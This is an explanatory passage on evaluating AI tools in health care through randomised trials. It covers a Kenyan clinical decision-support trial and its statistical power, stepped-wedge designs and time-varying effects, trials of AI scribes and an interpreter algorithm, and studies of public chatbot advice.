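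The timing of the two studies may have blurred the comparison further, because some control officers may have recently learned from the AI. The earlier study ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial began on 22 April. If the trial's random assignment ignored the earlier one, about half of the control officers who had been in the earlier study would have used the tool until a few days before the trial. The same 16 clinics had also used an older version in mid-2024, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reviewed records from that use.

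### Why the adjusted result favours the AI

There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the AI and 94 among 4,654 without it. These raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the AI, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) leans in its favor.

The likeliest reason is that the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose, with invented failure rates, that patients at Zimmerman do worse than patients at Pipeline and that the AI cuts failures by a quarter at both:

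| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 4% of 401 = 16.0 | 3% of 1,088 = 32.6 |
| Pipeline | 1% of 585 = 5.9 | 0.75% of 90 = 0.7 |
| Both | 21.9 of 986 = 2.2% | 33.3 of 1,178 = 2.8% |

The AI helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The same problem arose with the useless assistant that strong staff preferred, but here chance produced the imbalance. A model that allows for differences between clinics removes most of the distortion.

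The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it relies on a statistical model and a small number of events. When the investigators also adjusted for patient and visit characteristics, the odds ratio moved to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). They report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model behind those estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the average. That is sensible when a typical clinic has about a dozen failures, though it makes the clinics look more alike than their own data would. Averaged over all patients, the model's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000.

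### Better notes and unchanged treatment

The effect on the written record was much clearer. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 consultations. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times as high for completeness (1.24 to 2.27). According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the panel didn't know which officers had used the AI.

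However, the panel was reading notes, and the software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into them, so a plan could look better even if the patient received the same medication. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics in which health workers drafted a care plan and could then revise it after AI feedback. The researchers checked both versions using physicians at the clinic and laboratory tests, which tied the assessment more closely to the patient.

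The Kenyan trial did record some specific actions. Before it began, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), published by PATH, the health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, listed high blood pressure, diabetes, child malnutrition and antibiotic prescribing as areas where the tool might improve care. Care did not clearly improve in any of them. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the relevant patients with the AI and 5.5% without it. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the AI and 79% without it. Some of these comparisons are very imprecise. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55, so a large change in either direction is possible.

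Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient with the AI ($0.04 to $0.25), while running the model cost $0.04, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software. Since officers prescribed antibiotics about as often in both groups, they may have been choosing cheaper ones. The investigators hadn't planned this analysis and looked at several types of drug, so the result needs confirming. Patient satisfaction didn't change (odds ratio 1.02, 0.70 to 1.49), which is unsurprising because patients never saw the tool.

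### The earlier study of 40,000 visits

Korom and colleagues call their work a "quality improvement study", but a footnote explains that Penda divided the officers at each clinic in a way equivalent to random assignment, with 57 in the AI group and 49 in the control group. Like the later trial, it was a cluster-randomised comparison. Assigning officers within each clinic should have protected it better against the imbalance that complicates that trial.

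A panel of 108 physicians reviewed 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, although two physicians reading the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

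The studies differ most in how hard anyone pushed officers to use the advice. In the first month of the earlier study, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as officers who couldn't see them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from a statistically unclear 4% in the first month to 13%.

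This coaching moves the study towards the explanatory end of the PRECIS-2 scale, unless clinics that buy the tool would coach their staff in the same way. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. For the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

### How many patients it would take

The formula for comparing two proportions shows why the later trial couldn't settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

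n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the chance of detection. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%, the bracket is 0.0353 and the squared difference is 0.000016, so n is about 17,300.

That assumes independent patients, but patients of the same officer resemble each other. A careful officer has fewer failures, so the ninetieth patient of one officer adds less information than the first patient of another. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the required sample:

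design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar the outcomes of one officer's patients are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5. This implies a ρ of only 0.0056, but the formula multiplies ρ by m − 1, or 89, so the trial needs 50% more patients.

| Change to detect | Per group, independent patients | Per group, design effect of 1.5 |
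|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 26,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death, 0.40% to 0.32% | 88,000 | 132,000 |

The first row shows the effect the investigators planned for, and their target of 9,000 patients in total left room for dropouts. They later blamed the limited precision partly on a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, the same as in their calculation. They were optimistic in assuming that the AI would halve it. If the true fall was from 2.0% to 1.6%, the trial had little more than a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

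The last row shows the same one-fifth reduction as the second, but the events are five times rarer, so the trial needs about five times as many patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, put the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

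Running the trial for longer at the same clinics wouldn't have been enough either. As each officer sees more patients, m rises and so does the design effect. With 52 officers per group and a ρ of 0.0056, each group could never provide more information than about 9,300 independent patients (52 divided by 0.0056). Reaching 26,000 patients per group with 90 patients per officer would take about 580 officers across both groups, and Penda has little more than 100. The true ρ may be lower than the planners assumed, which would raise the limit, but a much larger trial would almost certainly need other clinic networks.

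### Explaining the null result

The simplest explanation is that the tool does not help patients. The confidence interval is consistent with this, and the lack of change in diagnoses and prescriptions is probably the best evidence for it. The adjusted estimate and the eight-day calls in the earlier study both suggest a benefit, but both results could be due to chance.

The trial's result is also consistent with a small benefit, and there is reason to expect one. The earlier study's figures imply that its reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of control visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of control patients in the trial. Most of those errors must have had no visible effect within two weeks, partly because many common illnesses clear up by themselves. If failures fell by 13%, in proportion to treatment errors, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.74%. Detecting that drop would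 take about 43,000 patients per group, before allowing for clustering.

Such an effect could still be worthwhile, because at four cents a patient in model fees, preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would cost $8 per failure. The trial doesn't establish the benefit, but it gives clinics that already have the tool little reason to switch it off. The halving of failures that the investigators had planned for looks unlikely, because an odds ratio of about 0.5 falls outside the interval.

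The 2% failure rate left little room for improvement, and clinics with sicker patients would have more. Penda's existing quality of care may also have limited the gains. It audits its clinicians regularly, and Korom and colleagues report that an older reminder system, together with other improvements, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A weaker clinic might well gain more, although a 57% error rate suggests that Penda's officers still had plenty of room to improve, at least on paper.

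Follow-up may also have been too short. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and he might well have been counted as a success after a phone call two weeks later. Outcomes measured at 14 days would not reliably capture cases like his. Short follow-up is a less convincing explanation for common chronic diseases. Treating high blood pressure takes years to prevent a stroke, but clinicians record the diagnosis the same day, and the AI group had no more of those diagnoses than the control group.

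Treatment failure may also be a flawed measure because a tool that improved prescribing could send more patients back to a clinic. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones, perhaps because people who expect an antibiotic and don't get one go looking for it. The trial's expert panel would presumably have discounted some of those visits.

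Finally, officers often didn't take the advice. They fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed, and the panel considered their decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The earlier study shows that coaching can change this. Officers shouldn't follow every alert, since the panel rated 4.2% of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But the advice will have little effect if officers mostly act on only part of it.

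The evidence seems to fit best with a small benefit, made smaller because officers followed only some of the advice and because control officers had already learned from the tool. There is still a serious possibility that the tool has no benefit. A trial that randomly assigned some officers to the tool with coaching and others to the tool alone would show how much the benefit depends on officers following the advice.

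### A Chinese trial that measured minutes

Trials of other medical chatbots have found clearer effects on outcomes that are easier to change. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes the specialist a report. The researchers analysed 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China, who used the chatbot alone, used it with staff help or didn't use it. Because patients used the chatbot before the consultation, the researchers could randomise individual patients. The 111 specialists saw patients from all the groups, so differences between doctors largely cancelled out.

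Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it, a 29% reduction. Every patient has a consultation length but only one in fifty has a treatment failure, so detecting a difference in length takes fewer patients. With the variation in this trial, about 60 per group would have been enough.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Those who used the chatbot spent about three and a half minutes with it first, so their total time went up. They rated communication with the doctor higher than the control group did (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5), but patients knew whether they had used the chatbot. Specialists rated the chatbot's reports far more useful for coordinating care (3.69 against 1.73). Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that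 the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any structured report would have scored better.

Basu considers the shorter consultations the most robust of the main findings, but doubts that shorter is better when visits are already so brief. The trial didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, return visits or harm to patients. Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the notes doctors wrote for patients who had used the chatbot and those who hadn't. They take this as a sign that doctors weren't simply copying the AI, but it could equally mean that the chatbot sped up consultations without changing the care.

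## Stepped-wedge trials of AI tools introduced in stages

Half the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial had to work without the AI until the trial ended. An organisation that has already decided to give everyone a tool may not accept that, and it often can't train everyone in the same week anyway. A stepped-wedge trial uses this delay by starting all groups without the tool and then introducing it to them in random order until every group has it.

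UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, tested an AI scribe this way. A scribe of this kind records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), practitioners got access from week 1, 7 or 13, depending on their wave:

| | Before week 1 | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | From week 13 |
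|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (22 people) | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Wave 2 (21 people) | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Wave 3 (23 people) | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, consider a stepped-wedge trial a reasonable choice when managers would refuse any other randomised evaluation, when clinics will join only if they are sure to get the tool during the study, or when the installation team can handle only a couple of sites at a time. The design can also need fewer clusters than a parallel trial, in which one group has the tool and the other doesn't over the same period.

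They reject the common argument that a stepped wedge is more ethical because everyone benefits. If people already know the tool works, there is no good reason to make anyone wait for it, and if they don't, it is fair to leave some people without it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* takes a similar view, but accepts the design when an organisation is introducing something mainly for its benefits and has to do so in stages. Somebody will go last in any case, and randomising the order gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations.

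### Why calendar time has to be in the model

In the table, the cells with AI mostly fall in later months than the cells without it, so anything else that changes over that time can look like an effect of the tool.

Suppose the scribe saves no time, but improvements to the record system cut the time everyone spends on a note from 10 minutes to 9, then 8, then 7 over the four periods. The six cells without AI average 9.3 minutes (three at 10, two at 9 and one at 8). The six cells with AI average 7.7 minutes (one at 9, two at 8 and three at 7). In a simple comparison, the scribe appears to save 1.7 minutes per note. Hemming and Taljaard point out that this design has built-in confounding, which other randomised designs try to minimise.

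Comparing waves within the same period correctly gives zero here. *Five questions* calls these comparisons "vertical" because they run down a column of the table, and calls before-and-after comparisons along a row "horizontal". Vertical comparisons keep the protection of randomisation. *Statistical efficiency and optimal design for stepped cluster studies* describes the advantage of horizontal comparisons as each cluster serving as its own control. This is valuable when some practitioners are always much slower or more exhausted than others, but it works only if the analyst can separate the tool's effect from changes over time.

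### The Hussey and Hughes model

The standard analysis uses both kinds of comparison. It follows a model that the statisticians Hussey and Hughes published in 2007:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + δXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

- Yᵢⱼₖ is one observed outcome, such as the minutes spent on note k at clinic i in period j.
- μ is the average outcome in the first period, when nobody has the tool.
- βⱼ is the change from the first period to period j that would have happened without the tool. In the example above, the four values are 0, −1, −2 and −3.
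- Xᵢⱼ is 1 if clinic i has the tool in period j and 0 if it doesn't.
- δ is the effect of the tool.
- αᵢ is the clinic's usual distance above or below the average. The model treats these distances as random draws from a bell curve with variance τ².
- εᵢⱼₖ is the remaining variation between observations, with variance σ².

When a trial randomises individuals, as in Wisconsin, i stands for one practitioner instead of a clinic.

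The model's two most important assumptions here are that every clinic has the same βⱼ and that there is only one δ. Because βⱼ is shared, a new policy that speeds up notes at only some clinics can bias the result. Using a single δ assumes that the tool has its full effect as soon as a clinic starts using it and that the effect never changes, which suits a safety checklist better than software that people take weeks to learn.

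### How a growing benefit can disappear

Suppose there are two groups and three periods. Group A starts using a scribe in period 2 and group B in period 3. The scribe saves 2 minutes a day in a group's first period of use and 6 minutes in its second. Nothing else changes, so the minutes spent on notes each day are:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 58 | 54 |
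| Group B | 60 | 60 | 58 |

Between periods 1 and 2, group A improves by 2 minutes and group B doesn't change, so the estimated saving is 2 minutes. Between periods 2 and 3, group B starts using the scribe and improves by 2 minutes, while group A improves by another 4. The standard analysis uses group A as the comparison and estimates a saving of 2 − 4 = −2 minutes. The average of the two estimates is zero, although the scribe saved time in every period for everyone who had it.

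In general, the standard estimate in this design is

1.5 × (effect in the first period of use) − 0.5 × (effect in the second)

which here is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. The second effect counts negatively because group A, which is still improving, serves as a control group after it has started using the tool. Further improvement in group A looks like something that would have happened to group B anyway.

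De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, give a similar example in which effects of 1 and then 4 produce an estimate of −0.5. Economists often use nearly the same regression for rollouts whose order was not randomised. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found such regressions in about a fifth of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2012.

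The weights of 1.5 and −0.5 apply when the regression gives each group its own fixed level. In the Hussey and Hughes model, where those levels are random, the weights depend on

φ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of observations per cluster in each period. As φ approaches 1, the weights approach 1.5 and −0.5. If φ is 0.5, they are 1.33 and −0.33, and the estimated saving in the example is 0.67 minutes instead of zero. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, derive the weights for designs of any size and show that the effect at the longest exposure always gets a negative weight if φ is above zero. Large clusters push φ up. With an intracluster correlation of only 0.05, 50 people per cluster in each period give a φ of 0.72.

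For a trial with three starting groups, four periods and a φ of 0.65, their formula weights the effects in the first, second and third periods of use by about 1.12, 0.13 and −0.25. If the benefit grew from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5 points over those periods, its average would be 0.3, but the standard estimate would be about 0.03.

Kenny and colleagues found signs of this in real data. Twelve Australian hospital wards had withdrawn weekend health services in a random order. The standard model estimated that this lengthened patients' stays by about 12% (0.11 on the log scale). A model that let the effect vary with time since the change estimated about 26% (0.23). In a Washington State trial of treating infected patients' sexual partners without examining them first, the two models gave estimates of the effect on infections in opposite directions (odds ratios of 0.95 and 1.17), though both were compatible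 with no effect.

The problem can get worse with two interventions at once. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) calculates that analysing a gradual or delayed effect as an immediate one often produces a bias larger than the effect itself. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) explains that other mistakes in the model are usually less serious because analysts can handle them with robust standard errors.

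### Letting the effect change

The most direct remedy is to replace δ with a separate effect for each period since starting, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and average them. In the two-group example, the first comparison shows that δ₁ is 2 minutes. That accounts for all of group B's improvement in period 3, so there was no general trend, and group A's further 4 minutes must come from longer use. The estimate of δ₂ is therefore 6 minutes, which is correct.

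A standard stepped wedge gives an imprecise estimate of the long-term effect, because only the first group to start reaches the longest exposure, so the estimate depends heavily on a few clusters. In the Washington trial, the odds ratio for the long-term effect was 1.32, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 3.18. Kenny and colleagues found that collecting data for one or two more periods after everyone has started makes the long-term estimate considerably more precise, because more groups reach the longest exposure. The extra data improve the precision of the average effect estimate only a little.

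Researchers can also make the later groups wait longer. If group B didn't start until period 4, researchers could use period 3 to compare people in their second period of use with people who had never used the scribe. They can also leave out data from the first few weeks after each start, while staff are still learning. This changes the estimand to the effect on people who are used to the tool, which may be what a buyer wants to know, but it hides any time lost early on.

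These remedies assume that the effect depends on how long people have used the tool. It can also depend on the date, for example if the vendor updates the tool for every user on the same day. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, show that the standard model works fairly well when the effect varies by date, because it gives no date a negative weight. With three starting groups and four periods, it exactly recovers the average effect across dates, excluding the last period, which has no controls.

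However, the model with separate effects by time since starting can give badly wrong estimates when the effect depends on the calendar date instead. Lee and colleagues simulated a treatment whose effect fell from 6 to 0 over the trial and averaged about 1.3. The model's average estimate was negative, although the treatment never did harm. They don't consider effects that depend on both time since starting and date, but an AI tool could easily have one, because its users learn while its vendor changes the software.

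### Wisconsin's 66 practitioners

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by Afshar and Baumann, describes the methods of the Wisconsin trial. The investigators randomised 66 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at outpatient clinics and followed them for 24 weeks. Abridge's scribe drafted notes from recorded visits, and practitioners chose when to use it. The median practitioner used it for about 71% of notes.

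The trial's co-primary outcomes were professional fulfilment and a burnout score that combined work exhaustion with disengagement from other people. Both came from a standard questionnaire and used a five-point scale. The investigators divided the usual 5% false-positive rate equally between the two outcomes, so each result needed a P value below 0.025 to count as statistically significant.

Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises the published results:

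| Outcome | Effect of the scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and disengagement (co-primary) | −0.44 points | −0.62 to −0.25 |
| Professional fulfilment (co-primary) | +0.14 points | 0.004 to 0.28 |
| Time on notes | −0.36 hours a day | −0.55 to −0.17 |
| Work outside working hours | −0.50 hours a day | −0.90 to −0.09 |

The result for fulfilment missed the trial's threshold for significance, although its interval just excludes zero. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of scribe studies, gives the P value as 0.04.

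The reduction in after-hours work depends on a few extreme readings. When the investigators dropped the highest 3%, it shrank from 30 minutes a day to about 11, with an interval that reached zero. The reduction in note time was more robust, at about 22 minutes a day with all readings and 20 without the top 0.5%. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports 30 minutes less documentation a day, which matches the less robust result, for after-hours work.

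Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. This appears to be a simple before-and-after comparison, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed over those months. The −0.44 estimate is better evidence because it comes from a model with a term for each period.

Before the trial, wave 3 by chance had a higher average burnout score (2.74) than wave 1 (2.36) or wave 2 (2.33). Wave 3 also spent the longest time without AI, so a simple comparison within each period would make the scribe appear to help even if it had no effect. The model removes most of this difference because it uses repeated measurements of the same people. By the formula of Kenny and colleagues, a lasting gap of this size would shift the estimate by only about 0.05 points, far less than 0.44.

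The investigators looked for changes in the effect over time and found none, so a growing effect doesn't seem to have distorted the result either. But a trial of 66 people could miss a moderate change, and if the benefit did grow, the standard estimate would probably be too low.

A more serious concern is that the practitioners rated their own well-being and knew whether they had the scribe. All of them had agreed in advance to use it, and during the control periods they were waiting for something they wanted. Some of the improvement may come from relief at finally getting it. Relief is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because measured note time also fell, and nearly all of the ten people interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if the software were taken away.

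The results on billing codes are harder to interpret. Professional coders scored how well diagnoses in a sample of 6,110 notes matched the final bill, and notes written with AI averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. But the trial randomised when practitioners got access, and they then chose which visits to record, so they may have used the AI for easier visits. Coding accuracy also depends on the system around the scribe. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that, in the pilot phase, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to the note template, and recovered once the team redesigned the template and retrained users. If that had happened during the main trial, the scribe's effect on coding would have varied greatly from one month to the next, even though the scribe itself hadn't changed.

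### UCLA's parallel trial of two scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. All three groups ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. Clinic work is not typical around Thanksgiving and Christmas, but the holidays affected every group alike, so the investigators didn't need to model them.

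The primary outcome was time spent in each note. Compared with usual care, it fell by 9.5% with Nabla (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX (confidence interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise). The two intervals overlap considerably, so this doesn't establish that Nabla is better than DAX.

The trial measured the effect of having access to the scribes, but physicians used them in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's effect came from the visits in which physicians used it, the saving in those visits would be roughly a third. That figure is a guess at the effect of use, and physicians may have picked the visits where a scribe helps most.

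Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points with DAX (0.08 to 0.55) and by 0.23 with Nabla (a fall of 0.46 to a rise of 0.01). The investigators treat these as secondary findings that need confirmation. DAX users reported less exhaustion even though they saved little or no measurable time, so a scribe may make work less tiring without making it much shorter. People may also answer surveys more positively because they know they have a new tool. Users reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

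Both trials therefore point to less exhaustion. Wisconsin's estimate is larger, and its practitioners used the scribe far more, but the trials also differed in software and length. Both scores came from the same questionnaire, but Wisconsin's combined exhaustion with disengagement, while UCLA's covered only exhaustion. The gap between the estimates can't be attributed to any one of these differences. UCLA's comparison needs fewer assumptions about time, but its two months may have been too short for physicians to learn to use the scribes well.

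### Mayo Clinic's interpreter trial

Hospital patients who don't speak English well often go without an interpreter. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota built an algorithm to find the patients with the most complex needs. It gave language services a ranked list, and staff then messaged the patients' nurses to suggest an in-person interpreter. This is a prediction tool, not an assistant that talks to patients, but it raises the same design questions.

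*Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* (Barwise, Strechen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stepped-wedge trial across 35 hospital units, with changes every 60 days. In the control condition, clinicians had to request an interpreter on their own initiative, according to the trial's protocol, *Harnessing health information technology to promote equitable care*. Randomising whole units made sense because nurses who had received the messages might start requesting interpreters for other patients too.

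The comparison covered 749 control admissions and 672 with the algorithm. Patients got an interpreter about as quickly with the algorithm as without it (hazard ratio 1.02, interval 0.81 to 1.29). For the primary outcome, whether patients got an in-person interpreter at all, Barwise and colleagues describe the odds ratio as close to 1 or above it and conclude that the findings support a larger trial. That conclusion seems generous, since the data give little reason to expect a benefit, though they don't rule out a modest one.

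The intervention may have been too weak. The algorithm could help only if a nurse acted on the message and an interpreter was free, and the protocol mentions a shortage of interpreters. Some patients may also have been exposed to both conditions, which would blur the comparison. Hemming and Taljaard warn that patients with long stays may still be in hospital when their unit switches, and patients with complex needs tend to stay long and move between units.

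### Who the endpoints were about

| Trial | Clinicians and their records | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Fulfilment and burnout (co-primary), time on notes, after-hours work, billing codes | Follow-up within two weeks (secondary), interviews with 20 patients |
| UCLA | Time in notes (primary), burnout, task load, perceived accuracy | Adverse events |
| Mayo | None reported | Use of an in-person interpreter (primary), time until the first interpreter visit |

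The Wisconsin trial used a questionnaire to measure burnout among doctors, which is the outcome of interest to a health system that buys scribes to reduce it. A doctor's burnout score is at best a surrogate endpoint for patients, and neither scribe trial tested whether patients did better. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more attentive, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part, and there was no control group. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* calls for longer studies of the quality, cost and experience of care.

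The interpreter trial measured something closer to patient outcomes, since getting an interpreter is part of a patient's care. But getting an interpreter still comes a step before outcomes such as understanding a diagnosis or avoiding a medication mistake.

### Choosing between a stepped wedge and a parallel trial

Wisconsin's planning figures make it possible to compare the designs directly. The investigators expected a correlation of 0.65 between one practitioner's answers in different surveys. If everyone answers four surveys, one of them before the trial, these are the numbers of practitioners that would give the same precision:

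| Design | Practitioners needed |
|---|---|
| Stepped wedge, assuming a constant effect | 66 |
| Stepped wedge, letting the effect change with time since starting | About 140 |
| Parallel trial in which half wait until the end | About 77 |

The stepped-wedge trial needs about 11 fewer people than the parallel trial if the effect is immediate and constant, but nearly twice as many if the analysis has to allow for learning. The parallel trial needs the same number in either case, because its control group has never used the tool.

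Researchers can still promise everyone the tool in a parallel trial of that kind, but about 38 people have to start at once instead of 22, and the other half must wait until the study ends. Hemming and Taljaard note that researchers can run a parallel trial in batches when installers are busy. This approach becomes impractical only if the installers can handle just a couple of clusters at a time.

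A stepped wedge is easier to justify when the clusters are few, large and very different from one another. Penda's 16 Kenyan clinics, for instance, were too few to split safely into two comparable groups. A stepped wedge would have allowed each clinic to be compared with itself before and after it received the tool, but with so few clinics, the result would also have been more sensitive to trends that differed between them.

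The length of each step should also depend on how quickly the outcome can change. Time spent on notes can change within days, so six-week steps are long enough. Hospital admissions from badly controlled diabetes might take a year or more to change, so a stepped wedge with three starting dates would last several years. With shorter steps, researchers would count patients as treated before the tool could help them.

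For most AI assistants, a parallel trial with a waiting list is a better choice than a stepped wedge if managers will accept it. Stepped-wedge analyses work worst when people are learning to use a tool and the software changes during the study, and both happen with these assistants. A stepped wedge is still much better than switching the tool on everywhere and comparing this year with last year.

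A stepped-wedge trial also ends with no control group, because everyone eventually gets the tool. From week 13, all 66 Wisconsin practitioners had the scribe, so the trial couldn't show by direct comparison whether the benefit lasted. Afshar and Baumann report that UW Health has since expanded the scribe to 556 practitioners and aims for 800. If it had randomly assigned people in each new batch to start immediately or six months later, it could have used the expansion to run a six-month comparison with several hundred people.

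## Trials of chatbots used by the public

People use chatbots at home whenever they like, to ask about health, work or relationships, whereas a hospital decides which clinicians get an AI tool and when. Researchers studying home use mostly recruit people online and randomise them individually, which avoids the clustering that greatly reduced the Kenyan trial's precision. Choosing a comparator is harder. Depending on the trial, the comparison group searched the web, chatted about hobbies, received children's books, went to group therapy or waited. The trials also took their last measurements anywhere from a few minutes after a conversation to a year later. These differences in comparator and timing explain much of why the results look so contradictory.

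### A chatbot or a web search

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models alone were far better at naming a relevant medical condition than people consulting the same models. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that models alone made the right choice more than 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for people using them.

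To measure the effect of using a chatbot, which neither gap does, the trial included a control group who worked through the scenarios without an assigned chatbot. According to Reuters (2026), people with a chatbot made no better decisions than people using other methods, such as an ordinary internet search. The control group is close to a usual-care control, in which people get whatever help they would have had anyway. It is the right comparison for someone with a sore throat who is deciding between a chatbot and a search engine.

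The participants weren't ill, though, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Usual methods also change. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a control group told today to search as normal would use a fair amount of AI.

### Personal advice or a chat about hobbies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a larger trial in which 2,302 British adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Eight of the nine randomised groups discussed a real problem with their health, career or relationships. The ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest.

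The eight advice groups came from a factorial design, which switched each of three features on or off: instructions that stressed safety, instructions to give concrete actions, and access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Because everyone in these groups counts towards all three comparisons, each comparison has about 1,000 people on each side, even though a single group has only about 256.

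Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o gives suggestions about hobbies too. The randomised effect is the difference between the groups, about 16 percentage points. People also seemed to follow serious advice nearly as readily as trivial advice. Among people whose advice GPT-4o later graded as high-stakes, more than 60% reported following it.

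Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into a single score:

| Comparison | Difference in well-being | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice v hobbies, straight after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Advice v hobbies, after 2–3 weeks | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Personalised v non-personalised advice, after 2–3 weeks | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
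| Personalised advice v hobbies, after 2–3 weeks | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

(A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.) If the researchers had stopped measuring after the conversation, they would have concluded that personal advice makes people feel slightly worse, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The null result in the second row is more informative than the Kenyan one because it makes a benefit above 0.04 unlikely.

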